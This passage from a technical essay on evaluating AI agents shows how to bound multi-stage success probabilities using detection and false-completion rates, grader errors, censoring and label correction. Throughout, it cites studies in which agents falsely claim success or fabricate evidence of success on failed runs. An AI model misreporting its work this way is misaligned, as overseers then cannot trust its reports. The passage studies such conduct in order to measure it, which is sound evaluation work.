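Wang and colleagues also looked for such errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. The error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of these no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but they never fully removed the error.

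That last result is less striking than it sounds, because a run in which the agents removed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. A language model also made the annotations, and no human checked their reliability. A more useful finding is that, according to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error.

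A new error may also be more likely once a run already contains one. Wang and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 in which 90.5% of code edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Part of the difference could arise because harder tasks produce more failed edits. False claims also cluster in runs that have gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of it began at or after the point of no observed recovery. An *f* measured from correct starts may therefore be too low for a run that already contains an error.

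*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors at a constant rate would predict, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. Correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly, as with the model that either completes every stage or refuses throughout. A faster decline requires later steps to have lower success rates, as they would if earlier errors made them harder.

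### When attempting a repair is worthwhile

A repair attempt can also break a run that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured both effects in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They sometimes replaced the agent's current observation with one from two actions earlier. Then they split the run into two copies and had the agent look around again in one of them. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference in outcome came from the extra look.

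Among 106 tasks with an outdated observation, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observation was correct, it turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. If these rates held elsewhere, looking again in every run would raise the success rate only if more than 4/11 (36%) of runs contained an error. In the stage example, 38% of the runs that go on to stage 2 are false starts, so looking again in every run would gain almost nothing.

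Timing also mattered. In the 93 of these tasks that the agent had completed without interference, looking immediately after an outdated observation gave a net gain of 7 successes, and looking one action later gave a net gain of 11. The samples are too small to show which delay is best.

New information wasn't the main reason the extra look helped. In a separate set of tasks, a full look rescued ten runs, and eight of those also succeeded when the agent took the same action but didn't see the result. Interrupting the agent may have been enough to change its course. An evaluator who estimates *g* from interrupted runs could therefore overstate how often the agent would recover without an interruption.

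## Whether leaving these probabilities out raises or lowers an upper bound

Leaving out the detection probability *d* and the false-completion probability *f* can raise or lower an upper bound, depending on what the evaluator counted as success in the stage trials and who recognises success in the runs that the bound covers. For an agent that works unaided, leaving out *d* usually makes the bound too high, which is safe. If someone will check or announce the agent's progress, leaving out *f* can make the bound too low, which is unsafe because the agent then succeeds more often than the evaluator said it could.

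### Comparing the measured factor with the factor in use

Let $q_i$ be the rate that the evaluator measures for stage *i* and puts into the product. Let $t_i$ be the chance that the agent gets through that stage in the runs being bounded, given that it got through the earlier ones. Then

$$\frac{\text{claimed bound}}{\text{true probability}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_i}{t_i}$$

The bound holds if $q_i \ge t_i$ at every stage. If some measured factors are too high and others too low, the errors may cancel, but an evaluator can't rely on that without knowing their sizes. Small errors also compound, so five factors that are each 10% too low give a product that is 41% too low.

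This condition resembles the transport assumption of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. It can fail even in an identical environment if the agent is told about its progress, because the agent then gets corrections it never got in the trials.

The table applies the comparison to five copies of the server stage, with no step limit. For unaided runs, it uses the strict case, in which the agent must recognise success at every stage and never repairs a false start. It also assumes enough trials to know each rate exactly, so it doesn't cover how to bound a rate from zero successes.

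| What the trials count | Runs being bounded | Measured factor and product | Factor and product in use | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone ever reached | Unaided | 0.500, 0.031 | 0.421, 0.013 | 2.4 times too high |
| Milestone true at the end | Unaided | 0.474, 0.024 | 0.421, 0.013 | 1.8 times too high |
| Agent's own declaration | Unaided | 0.684, 0.150 | 0.421, 0.013 | 11 times too high |
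| Recognised success, unaided | Checked | 0.421, 0.013 | 0.571, 0.061 | 4.6 times too low |
| Recognised success, unaided | Announced | 0.421, 0.013 | 0.667, 0.132 | 10 times too low |
| Milestone reached before any false claim | Announced | 0.500, 0.031 | 0.667, 0.132 | 4.2 times too low |
| Recognised success, multiplied by *d* again | Unaided | 0.374, 0.007 | 0.421, 0.013 | 1.8 times too low |
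| Milestone true at the end, but the grader misses one success in five | Unaided | 0.379, 0.008 | 0.421, 0.013 | 1.7 times too low |
| Milestone true at the end, multiplied by *d* = 0.7 from a poor prompt | Unaided, better prompt | 0.332, 0.004 | 0.421, 0.013 | 3.3 times too low |

The first six rows reuse the stage chain's rates. In the last three, the measured factors are 0.421 × 0.889 = 0.374 for counting *d* twice, 0.474 × 0.8 = 0.379 for the grader, and 0.474 × 0.7 = 0.332 for the poor prompt.

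The product 0.031, which appears in two rows, is more than twice the true probability for an unaided agent but less than a quarter of the true probability for an agent that someone keeps informed. The same trials can therefore give an upper bound that is safe for one use but not for another.

If only the final state of the world matters, the agent doesn't have to recognise success in the last stage, and the unaided product rises from 0.013 to 0.015. The errors change slightly in size, but none changes direction.

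The gaps are much smaller for an agent that rarely misjudges its own work. In the robot-arm benchmark of Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts, reported 54 of those successes and falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures. Over five stages at these rates, the product would be 0.19 for recognised success, 0.21 for true success and 0.25 for declared success. The choice of score would therefore hardly matter for GPT-6 Astra, at least on tasks like these. The same three products are 0.025, 0.029 and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's own software.

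### Scores that count too much

Stopping every trial as soon as the agent reaches the milestone is one way to overcount successes. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose among learned robot skills and combined them into longer tasks. A program called the executor ran each skill, checked after every step whether the overall goal had been met, and interrupted the robot as soon as it had.

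The best system succeeded in 92.5% of tasks that started or ended partway through a sequence it had been shown. But in two of the three sets of tests, all 173 successes by systems directed by a language model ended after the goal had held for a single step. The evaluation code had a rule requiring the goal to hold for 300 steps, but the executor always stopped the run before this rule could take effect. In one run counted as a success, the robot's block was still falling at about 1.7 metres per second.

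Jiang and colleagues state that their results don't isolate the agent's ability to stop unaided. If a robot has to notice success by itself and sometimes overlooks or undoes it, a bound that uses 92.5% as a stage factor would therefore be too high. The size of the error is unknown because no trial continued long enough to measure it. If the harm occurs as soon as the robot reaches the goal, however, it is right to count the first time the robot gets there.

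Counting the agent's own declarations can inflate a bound much more. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents based on seven models to copy a file to a second storage site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program checked the site every three seconds for 30 seconds. The file arrived in time in 33 of 56 unaided runs. The agents reported completion in 24 of those 33 runs, but also in 21 of the 23 failed runs. These counts give *s* = 0.59, *d* = 0.73 and *f* = 0.91.

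The agents declared success in 80% of runs but achieved a recognised success in only 43%. If five stages all behaved this way, the declared rates would multiply to 0.34 and the recognised rates to 0.014, so a bound based on the declared rates would be 23 times too high.

The declared rate equals *sd* plus the rate of mistaken completions, so it can never fall below *sd* and is always a safe upper bound for strict unaided runs. In the server example it also exceeds the announced rate (0.684 against 0.667), but only by coincidence. If the same agent never made a false claim, it would declare success in 57% of trials and still succeed in 67% of announced runs.

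### Trials that end too early

An unaided agent's rate of recognised success can be far below the success rate of an agent with help. Orzechowski and colleagues repeated the file-copying task with a completion gate, meaning their program accepted an agent's work as complete only after finding the file at the second site. If the file wasn't there, the program either waited and checked again or called the agent again with the correct target. All 56 runs ended with the file in place. The first attempt was enough in 27, waiting was enough in 13, and the other 16 needed another call to the agent.

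A stage factor of 43%, taken from recognised success in the unaided runs, would have been too low to serve as an upper bound on the gated runs, which reached 100%. But the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of checking alone. Some agents had failed because they used a site's display name where the service needed its internal identifier, and the program gave them the right identifier. A person who only told them the file was missing would have helped less.

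An evaluator can make the same kind of error without asking what the agent believes. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials of the server stage and stops each one at the milestone or at the agent's first false claim, whichever comes first. The server starts in 50 trials, the agent makes a false claim in 25, and it gives up in 25. A grader that checks the machine's state without error records 50 successes and 50 failures, so the measured success rate is 0.5.

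In an announced run, someone would tell those 25 agents that the server isn't running, and they would go back to work. Two thirds of them, about 17, would then succeed, which raises the total to 67. The correction for rejected claims gives the same factor:

$$\frac{s}{1-(1-s)f} = \frac{0.5}{1-0.5\times 0.5} \approx 0.667$$

The evaluator left *f* out of the formula, but the false claims had already lowered *s*. Better grading can't remove this error, since every grade was correct. Readers can't detect it from the published rate either, because the success rate would still have been 0.5 if all 50 failures had been agents giving up. In that case, the announced rate would also have been 0.5. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs to know how the failed trials ended.

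UK AISI's general-purpose agent is subject to this error because it allows only one submission by default. If an agent would also learn from a rejected claim, the true rate in use is even higher.

A missing report can also end a run early. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues replayed 336 recorded runs of short scripted tasks under two stopping rules. When the rule depended on a progress marker that the model had to write, 114 runs ended correctly, compared with 164 when the software read progress from the environment. The marker rule cut off 62 runs because the model omitted the marker, but only 8 because it reported completion too soon.

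In live runs, success rose from 41% under the marker rule to 81% when the software kept control. The two setups also differed in their instructions and in how the software prompted the model to continue, so the difference in who decided when to stop explains only part of the gap. When the software kept control but didn't give the model permission to use default values, success was again 41%.

The kind of error that matters most may change as agents improve. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, compares a strong agent with a small one. The small agent reached its 100-step limit in 147 runs, and the grader scored 15 of those as correct. For runs like those 15, leaving out *d* makes a bound on unaided agents too high. The strong agent tended to stop early and claim success, so the larger concern there is false claims that end trials early and lower *s*. If this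 pattern is general, the safe error (a bound that is too high) shrinks and the unsafe error (a bound that is too low) grows as models get better, though two agents are weak evidence for a trend.

### Grading at the wrong moment

A deadline can lower *s* in the same way as a false claim. In the unaided runs of Orzechowski and colleagues, the file had arrived in 15 of 56 runs by 20 seconds, 33 by 30 seconds and 36 by 40 seconds. When the team added a 35-second delay to the transfer, none of the 56 unaided runs met the 30-second deadline. With the gate, which allowed more time and further calls, 53 of 56 runs delivered the file. If the real task has no such deadline, a stage factor of zero does not measure what the agent can do.

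Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested their robot skills before use. They ran each skill for a fixed time and then checked the final state. One skill for turning a peg scored 0 out of 12, although all twelve runs had met the success criterion about 200 steps before the check and then stopped meeting it. The language model controlling the skills could have switched to the next one while the criterion was still met.

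The misleading score also affected the robot's behaviour. In a version of the system without these test results, the language model tried this skill first in four of eight layouts, and the robot completed the task in all eight. With the test results, the model always started with a different skill, and the robot completed the task in one layout.

The agent reached the milestone at some point in all 12 trials here, but the milestone was no longer true at the end of any of them. An evaluator who can't tell when the agent will move on in real use should use the higher share, 12/12, for an upper bound.

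### Counting recognition twice

Multiplying a published success rate by *d* counts detection twice if the rate already requires the model to recognize its success. Benchmark success in *Done, But Not Sure*, for example, is already *sd*. For InternVL3.5-38B it is 17.4%, and multiplying by its *d* of 0.44 gives 7.6%. Over five similar stages, the product would be too low by a factor of about 63. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it would be only 11% too low, because its *d* is close to 1.

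The same confusion can arise in milestone evaluations that grade what the agent submits. Højmark and colleagues asked their agents to submit an answer at each milestone and checked it automatically. An agent that had the right answer but didn't submit it failed the milestone, so the measured success rate already depended on a form of recognition.

Another reason these rates were too low is that the models sometimes solved a milestone without showing it, for instance because they used the wrong syntax or forgot to submit. They could also guess the output of a long program without running it. In a full run, an agent that has the answer can use it in the next stage even if it hasn't submitted it.

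The milestone estimates of Højmark and colleagues fell below the true success rates when only the final answer counted, partly because some solutions weren't submitted and partly because some routes skipped a listed milestone. The experiments don't show how much each contributed. When full runs also had to submit every milestone in order, the estimates agreed with the true rates, within their error margins, on nine of ten tasks. This agreement doesn't rule out unsubmitted solutions, because a forgotten submission then lowers both the estimate and the true rate.

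### Graders that miss real successes

A grader can also miss successes that the agent did recognise. Orzechowski and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the file-copying runs from the agent's actions and final answer, without access to the storage site. With unreadable verdicts counted as rejections, it accepted none of the 23 failures and only 13 of the 33 successes. The agent's measured success rate would be 23% instead of 59%, and over five stages the product would be about 105 times too low. On a second task, deleting a file from every site, the judge accepted none of the 40 successes.

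The language-model judges that Advani tested on customer-service transcripts tended to make the opposite error, counting failures as successes when the closing message was confident. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge working from transcripts errs in a particular direction, and has to check its verdicts against the actual state of the world.

Leaving out *d* gives limited protection against missed successes. If a grader credits a share *c* of true successes and no failures, the measured factor is *cs*. This is at least *sd* only if *c* ≥ *d*, meaning that the grader is at least as good as the agent at spotting success. In the file-copying runs, *c* was 13/33 = 0.39 and *d* was 0.73, so the measured factor would have been too low even for unaided agents.

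Broken trials raise the same problem. *CURA* counts two of its 361 tasks as failures even though the agent wasn't at fault. A content filter stopped one run, and the benchmark's grader crashed in the other. The paper calls its results conservative for this reason. That is correct for a claim about how much an agent can do, but counting broken trials as failures can make an upper bound too low. Two tasks out of 361 hardly change a high success rate, but if an agent would pass a stage only once or twice in hundreds of trials, the broken trials could hide every success. For an upper bound, the evaluator should repeat such trials or count them as successes.

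### Numbers from a poor prompt

Using a better prompt in practice than the one used in testing can make every measured probability out of date. Orzechowski and colleagues compared their original prompt with one that also gave the exact target, the success condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until success or timeout. Failures fell from 23 of 56 runs to 8 of 56. If five stages each improved this much, the product of their success rates would rise from 0.07 to 0.46.

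Including *d* gives a tighter bound but adds the risk that the bound will be too low if *d* is higher in use than when it was measured. For MiMo-Embodied-7B, *d* was 0.68 with the warnings against hasty reports and 0.86 without them. If someone measured *d* with the warnings and the agent later ran without them, a five-stage product would be about 3.2 times too low, even if *s* stayed the same. Setting *d* to 1 avoids this error but gives a looser bound.

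Clearer signals from the environment can have a similar effect. In *Done, But Not Sure*, signals that an object was out of reach or a path was blocked raised Qwen3.6-27B's benchmark success from 37.8% to 49.9%. If the success probability of each of five stages rose by the same ratio, their product would roughly quadruple.

The unsafe error for *f* is an underestimate. The value of *f* affects an upper bound only if the agent gets another chance after a false claim. A larger *f* then means that more of the measured failures could still become successes. If the evaluator in the server example corrected the rate of 0.5 with *f* = 0.2 instead of *f* = 0.5, the factor would be 0.556 instead of 0.667, and the product would be 0.053 instead of 0.132.

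A prompt that prevents false claims also changes *s*, because an agent that hasn't declared itself done keeps working. If such a prompt removed all false claims in the server example and changed nothing else, the unaided agent's chance of completing all five stages would rise from 0.013 to 0.061, the same as in a checked run.

### Is it always safe to leave out *d*?

The plain product of success rates is still an upper bound without these probabilities if three premises about the evaluation hold. The true factor for each stage is *sd*, and *d* is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. Each *s* is therefore at least as large as *sd*, and the product of the *s* values is at least as large as the product of the *sd* values.

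Leaving out *d* gives the upper bound a safety margin only if the measured rate is *s*. A rate based on submissions or correct reports already includes *d*, so it is *sd* or less and the bound has no such margin. A grader that misses successes or checks at the wrong moment can lower the measured rate further.

The argument also assumes that *s* is no higher in real use than in the trials. That assumption fails if a false claim ended the trials but won't end the real run, or if the agent later gets a better prompt or more time. In the server example, the plain product of the *s* values is 0.024, which is above the strict unaided probability of 0.013 but far below the announced probability of 0.132.

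The least obvious premise is that *sd* is the right factor even for an unaided agent. Repaired and harmless false starts add successes that *sd* doesn't count. Let *U* = *s*(1 − *d*) be the probability of an undetected success and *M* = (1 − *s*)*f* the probability of a mistaken completion. With *g* for the chance of repairing a mistaken completion, *k* for the chance that it is harmless and *m* for the chance of moving on after an undetected success, as before, the factor in use is

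$$x = \frac{sd + mU + Mk}{1 - Mg}$$

Leaving out *d* and *f* is safe if *x* ≤ *s*. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *Mg* and using *s* − *sd* = *U* turns this into

$$M(k + sg) \le U(1-m)$$

The left side is what the agent gains by recovering from mistakes, and the right side is what it loses by failing to recognize its successes. The plain product is an upper bound only if the losses are at least as large as the gains.

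In the server example, *U* = 0.053 and *M* = 0.263. If the agent never moves on from an undetected success and no mistakes are harmless, the condition holds as long as *g* is at most 0.42. With *g* = 0.5, the true end-to-end probability is 0.027 and the plain product is 0.024, so the plain product is not an upper bound even when nobody helps the agent.

The condition fails at a lower repair rate when an agent detects its successes well but makes many false claims. In 1,000 episodes of household tasks in *Done, But Not Sure*, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 13 times without correctly reporting it and falsely reported success 225 times. A stage with those rates would break the condition if the agent repaired more than about 10% of its mistakes. InternVL3.5-38B succeeded 225 times without correctly reporting it and falsely reported success 49 times, so the condition holds for any repair rate if undetected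 successes end the run. These counts come from whole tasks, but they show that leaving both probabilities out is riskier when *d* is higher.

The argument therefore holds for an unaided agent under fairly demanding conditions. The trials must match real use in prompt, budget and environment, and the grader must not miss successes. The agent must rescue few enough of its mistakes to satisfy the inequality. Alternative routes to the goal and causes shared between stages must not raise the true probability, since they can make any product of stage rates too low. If all this holds in the strict case, the plain product is too high by a factor of 1/*d* per stage. Over five stages, the factor is 1.8 in the server example and about 63 with InternVL's *d*.

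An evaluator who doesn't know whether anyone will help the agent can measure announced runs, in which false claims don't end the trial and someone tells the agent when it reaches a milestone. In the server example, this gives an upper bound of 0.132, which also holds for checked runs and for unaided runs with any amount of repair. The bound may not hold if a missed milestone turns out to be harmless, or if the agent gets help beyond progress reports, such as the correct identifier for a storage site.

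## Estimating the probabilities from transcripts

To estimate *s*, *d* and *f*, an evaluator has to place each stage trial in the outcome table. A transcript usually shows more clearly whether the agent treated the stage as complete than whether the milestone held. If an agent writes that the database server is up, the transcript may look much the same whether or not the server is running. The evaluator therefore has to collect some of the evidence during the trial.

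### What to record

The following procedure is a construction that borrows parts from published studies.

1. Write the milestone as a program and test it on known states. It should pass when the milestone holds and fail when any required condition is missing. Smyth and colleagues tested their planted defects this way. A model that saw only the relevant files had to report each defect, and had to stay silent once they had removed it.
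2. Save a snapshot of the environment after every action that could change it, and run the program on copies once the trial is over. The check then can't disturb the agent's work or give away the answer.
3. Have the software around the agent log when the agent claims completion, when it first acts on the milestone, and why the run ended. The snapshots show when the milestone first held and when the agent undid it.
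4. Let the agent continue for a few steps after a claim, because the belief label depends on what it does next. Grade the snapshot from the moment of the claim, since later damage belongs to the next stage.
5. Give the transcript to a person or model who hasn't seen the program's results, and ask only whether the agent treated the stage as complete.
6. Combine the two labels into one of the four outcomes.

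In one trial of the server stage, the log might look like this:

| Step | Server running? | What the agent does | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Starts the service and reads "starting" | Milestone first holds |
| 12 | No | Removes the server and starts over | Milestone undone |
| 20 | Yes | Starts the service again | Milestone holds again |
| 21 | Yes | Writes that the server should be up | Possible claim |
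| 22 | Yes | Tries to create a user | Acts on the milestone |

This is a recognised success, and a grader who looked only at the end would have recorded a pass. The grader would have needed the full log to see that the agent had already succeeded at step 9 and then destroyed its work.

Asking a model to reconstruct such a log afterwards is risky. Bi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 complete records of failed runs and asked which step caused the failure. On a set of runs with deliberately inserted errors, the models named the exact step only 2% to 4% of the time. A method that first broke each run into structured steps reached about 30%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because finding the cause of a failure is harder than finding a claim of completion. Still, logging the step number during the run takes almost no effort.

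The belief labeller should be blind to the truth because many claims are ambiguous. A labeller who knows whether the server crashed may read "should be up" as a false claim if it did and a correct one if it didn't, which would raise both *d* and *f*. Blinding is never complete, since the commands' output often reveals the truth, but the labeller doesn't need to see the final grade.

Smyth and colleagues instead used a model to classify each agent's claims and told it which files the agent had opened. This was convenient because their categories depend on whether a claim matches the record. For a stage chain, a blind labeller could list what the agent claimed to have read, and a program could compare that list with the record.

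### A hundred trials of the server stage

Suppose 100 unaided trials give these counts, chosen to match the stage chain without a step limit:

| | Agent treats the stage as complete | Agent does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone holds | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Milestone does not hold | 26 | 27 | 53 |

The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than the usual "plus or minus" intervals when a sample is small or a rate is near 0 or 1.

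| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | Trials behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 47/100 = 0.47 | 0.38–0.57 | 100 |
| *d* | 42/47 = 0.89 | 0.77–0.95 | 47 |
| *f* | 26/53 = 0.49 | 0.36–0.62 | 53 |
| *sd* | 42/100 = 0.42 | 0.33–0.52 | 100 |

The estimates of *s* and *d* multiply back to the share of recognised successes, because the 47 cancels:

$$\hat s\,\hat d = \frac{47}{100}\times\frac{42}{47} = \frac{42}{100}$$

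An evaluator who only wants the strict product can therefore count recognised successes without estimating *d*. The direct count also gives a tighter interval, 0.33–0.52, than multiplying the ends of the intervals for *s* and *d*, which gives 0.29–0.54. Separate estimates are useful for predicting what happens when the prompt or the checking rule changes.

Only 47 of the 100 trials can be used to estimate *d*, and a lower success rate would leave fewer. If the agent succeeded in 5 trials and recognised 4 of those successes, the interval for *d* would run from 0.38 to 0.96. Starting trials with the server already running, without telling the agent, would provide more data. In the stage chain, however, those trials would give a *d* of 0.76 instead of 0.89, because they skip the moment when the agent starts the server and often notices at once. An upper bound that used 0.76 could be too low.

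All these intervals assume independent trials. If the 100 trials start from only ten snapshots, trials from the same snapshot will tend to have similar outcomes, and the intervals will be too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole scientific papers, each with all its reviews, instead of single comparisons. An evaluator can likewise resample whole snapshots, recalculate *s*, *d* and *f* thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results for each as its interval.

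### Runs that hit the budget

If the evaluator wants *s*, *d* and *f* for exactly the step limit used in a trial, they can correctly count a trial that reaches that limit without a claim as one with no claim. For a longer limit, the trial is censored, meaning the evaluator knows that it hadn't ended by the original limit but not how it would have ended.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses this approach for language models answering questions. It measures time in output tokens, treats correct and incorrect completion as competing events, and treats answers still unfinished at the limit as censored. Events compete when one prevents the others. For example, an agent that gives up in a stage trial can't later make a false claim.

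Another example has 100 trials, half with a limit of 10 steps and half with a limit of 20. In the first ten steps, 20 trials end in recognised success, 14 in mistaken completion and 16 with the agent giving up. Of the 50 trials still running, 25 have the short limit and stop at step 10. The other 25 continue. In the next ten steps, 5 of them end in recognised success, 4 in mistaken completion and 4 with the agent giving up, and the remaining 12 reach the longer limit.

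The chance of recognised success within 20 steps is the chance of getting it in the first ten steps, plus the chance of still running after ten steps times the success rate among the trials that continued:

$$0.20 + 0.50\times\frac{5}{25} = 0.30$$

Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence. The same calculation gives 0.22 for mistaken completion and 0.24 for giving up, which leaves 0.24 for trials still running at step 20. Simpler methods give different success probabilities, 25/100 = 0.25 if we count every cut-off trial as a failure and 25/63 ≈ 0.40 if we drop them all.

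A subtler mistake is to treat mistaken completions and agents that gave up as censored too. The standard Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares of trials that haven't yet succeeded, then gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that such estimates describe an ideal world in which the other kinds of event don't exist, which here would mean that agents never give up or make false claims.

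Evaluators sometimes want to know how agents would do in that imaginary world. They can estimate the success rate of a checked run from unaided trials by censoring only the mistaken completions and still counting agents that give up. For the stage chain with no step limit, this estimate is about 0.58, compared with a true rate of 0.57. The estimate is slightly too high because none of the censored agents had a running server, while some of the remaining agents had one and hadn't noticed.

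Censoring also requires that the cut-off be unrelated to how the trial would have gone. A step limit fixed in advance usually meets this condition, but a time limit may not, because an agent stuck on a slow, failing installation uses more time per step. No method can estimate what happens after step 20 if no trial ran that long.

Models can be cut off for different reasons on the same tasks. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's history, sorts unsuccessful runs into those that hit a time limit, hit a step limit, submitted a wrong answer, or failed in some other way. On coding tasks, a GLM model often ran out of time under some of these methods, while a Devstral model often ran out of steps under others. The study had to infer some timeouts on a second benchmark. Evaluators can avoid this by logging the reason when each run stops.

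Evaluators can also use the timing of claims. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the chance that an agent makes its first claim at each step, given that it hasn't made one yet, and censors agents that haven't made a claim by step 20. The model is a logistic regression with a separate baseline for every step, so it can show whether a prompt makes claims more likely after accounting for how far the run has progressed. In a stage trial, the evaluator should fit one such model to the steps where the milestone holds and another to the steps where it doesn't. A prompt that makes agents quicker to claim success whether or not the milestone holds would raise the probability of a claim in both models.

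### Runs that end without a status

Dropping runs in which the agent never declared a result can greatly change *f*. Advani excluded 3,120 AppWorld runs without a status, only 1,042 of which came from the two agent designs he kept.

| Agent design | False claims | *f*, runs with a status | Runs without a status | *f*, counting those as plain failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full code with reflection | 874 | 0.75 | 823 | 0.44 |
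| Function calling | 551 | 0.78 | 219 | 0.59 |
| Both | 1,425 | 0.76 | 1,042 | 0.49 |

The lowest plausible *f* for the two designs together is therefore 0.49, not the 0.29 that would follow if all 3,120 runs belonged to them. Among runs with a status, the two designs look almost equally prone to false claims, but the exclusion hides that the first design stops silently much more often.

The table assumes that every silent run failed. If the agent finished the task in some of them, those runs are undetected successes, so *d* would be lower and *f* would be higher than in the last column. Checking the final state of each run would show whether the agent had finished.

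### How reliable the labels are

When no program can check whether a milestone was reached, evaluators often ask a language model to judge from the transcript. Given one false success and one true one, Advani's best judge could pick out the false one about 64% of the time. This is equivalent to an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of about 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

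Every combination of the five judge models and five prompts scored below 0.65 on the τ²-bench runs. Showing the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. Simple classifiers based on counts of words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. On AppWorld, a classifier that saw only the sequence of app calls reached 0.95 at telling false claims from honest failures, while the best judge reached 0.54.

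The classifiers had the advantage of training on runs whose true outcome was known. When Advani trained one on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised this to 0.83. For a new stage, an evaluator would have to determine the true outcomes of a few hundred trials before such a classifier was useful. It would then be better for choosing which further trials to inspect than for replacing inspection.

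Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs finds 72% of false successes with a classifier and 13% with the best judge. These results aren't directly comparable, because the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the judge's runs. The AUROC scores, which don't depend on the mix of runs in this way, still favour the classifier.

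Labels for what the agent claimed are more reliable. Advani's text patterns agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. However, he excluded runs that the patterns had marked as ambiguous, which made up 21% of all failures. In 11 of the 17 cases where the patterns and the human disagreed, the human thought the message was ambiguous. The patterns therefore work well on clear messages, and evaluators should have people label the unclear ones. The patterns are also applied only to the last message, so they don't detect whether an agent that said "done" went back to work.

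### Correcting for label errors

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, a standard formula can correct the measured success rate. Let *Se* (sensitivity) be the chance that the grader accepts a true success, and *Sp* (specificity) the chance that it rejects a failure. The grader's acceptances are a mixture of true successes and wrongly accepted failures, so the expected share it accepts is

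$$p = s\,Se + (1-s)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for *s* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat s = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If the grader accepts 90% of true successes, rejects 95% of failures, and accepts 45 of 100 trials, the corrected estimate of the success rate is (0.45 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.47. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected share is too high when the true success rate is low and too low when it is high. For this grader, the uncorrected share equals the true rate when that rate is one third.

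The correction has a cost, because *Se* and *Sp* are themselves estimates from a limited number of hand-checked trials. If the evaluator has checked $m_1$ true successes and $m_0$ failures, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive for *n* trials is

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat s)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat s^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

In the example, the 95% margin is about ±0.13 with 50 checked trials of each kind, compared with ±0.10 for 100 trials that the grader labels perfectly. Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted version of this interval. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly.

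The correction is least useful for rare successes, which matter most in dangerous-capability evaluations. Take a stage that the agent passes once in 400 trials, and a grader that never misses a success but accepts 1% of failures. The expected share of accepted trials is

$$0.0025 + 0.9975\times 0.01 \approx 0.0125$$

This is five times the true rate, and four out of five recorded successes are false. If the grader accepts 5% of failures, the measured rate is 21 times the true rate.

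The formula can remove this excess, but only if the evaluator knows the false-positive rate very precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* estimated a specificity of 0.968 from 94 checked cases, which gives a Wilson interval of about 1% to 9% for the false-positive rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 400 would take roughly 1,200 known failures with no false positives. The formula can also give a negative success rate. The study sets such results to zero, which might be an acceptable point estimate but isn't an upper bound.

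Checking every recorded success by hand usually takes less work, since there are few of them. This removes false positives but doesn't find missed successes, so the evaluator also has to check a sample of the recorded failures.

A low-quality grader makes the formula's denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, small. This quantity, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts failures at the same rate as successes, in which case the formula divides by zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a small *J* magnifies any error in the assumed *Se* and *Sp*.

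Fiedler also found that *J* can vary widely between the models being graded. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In simulations, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores sometimes made the comparison worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. An evaluator should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each agent.

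For the four-outcome table, the evaluator should also measure the judge's error rates separately for trials with and without a claim. Suppose a judge accepts every true success, 30% of mistaken completions and 2% of plain failures. In the 100-trial example, it would count about 8 of the 26 mistaken completions as successes, and the measured *f* would fall from 0.49 to 0.41. Using a single average specificity would still correct *s*, but not the split between the two kinds of failure.

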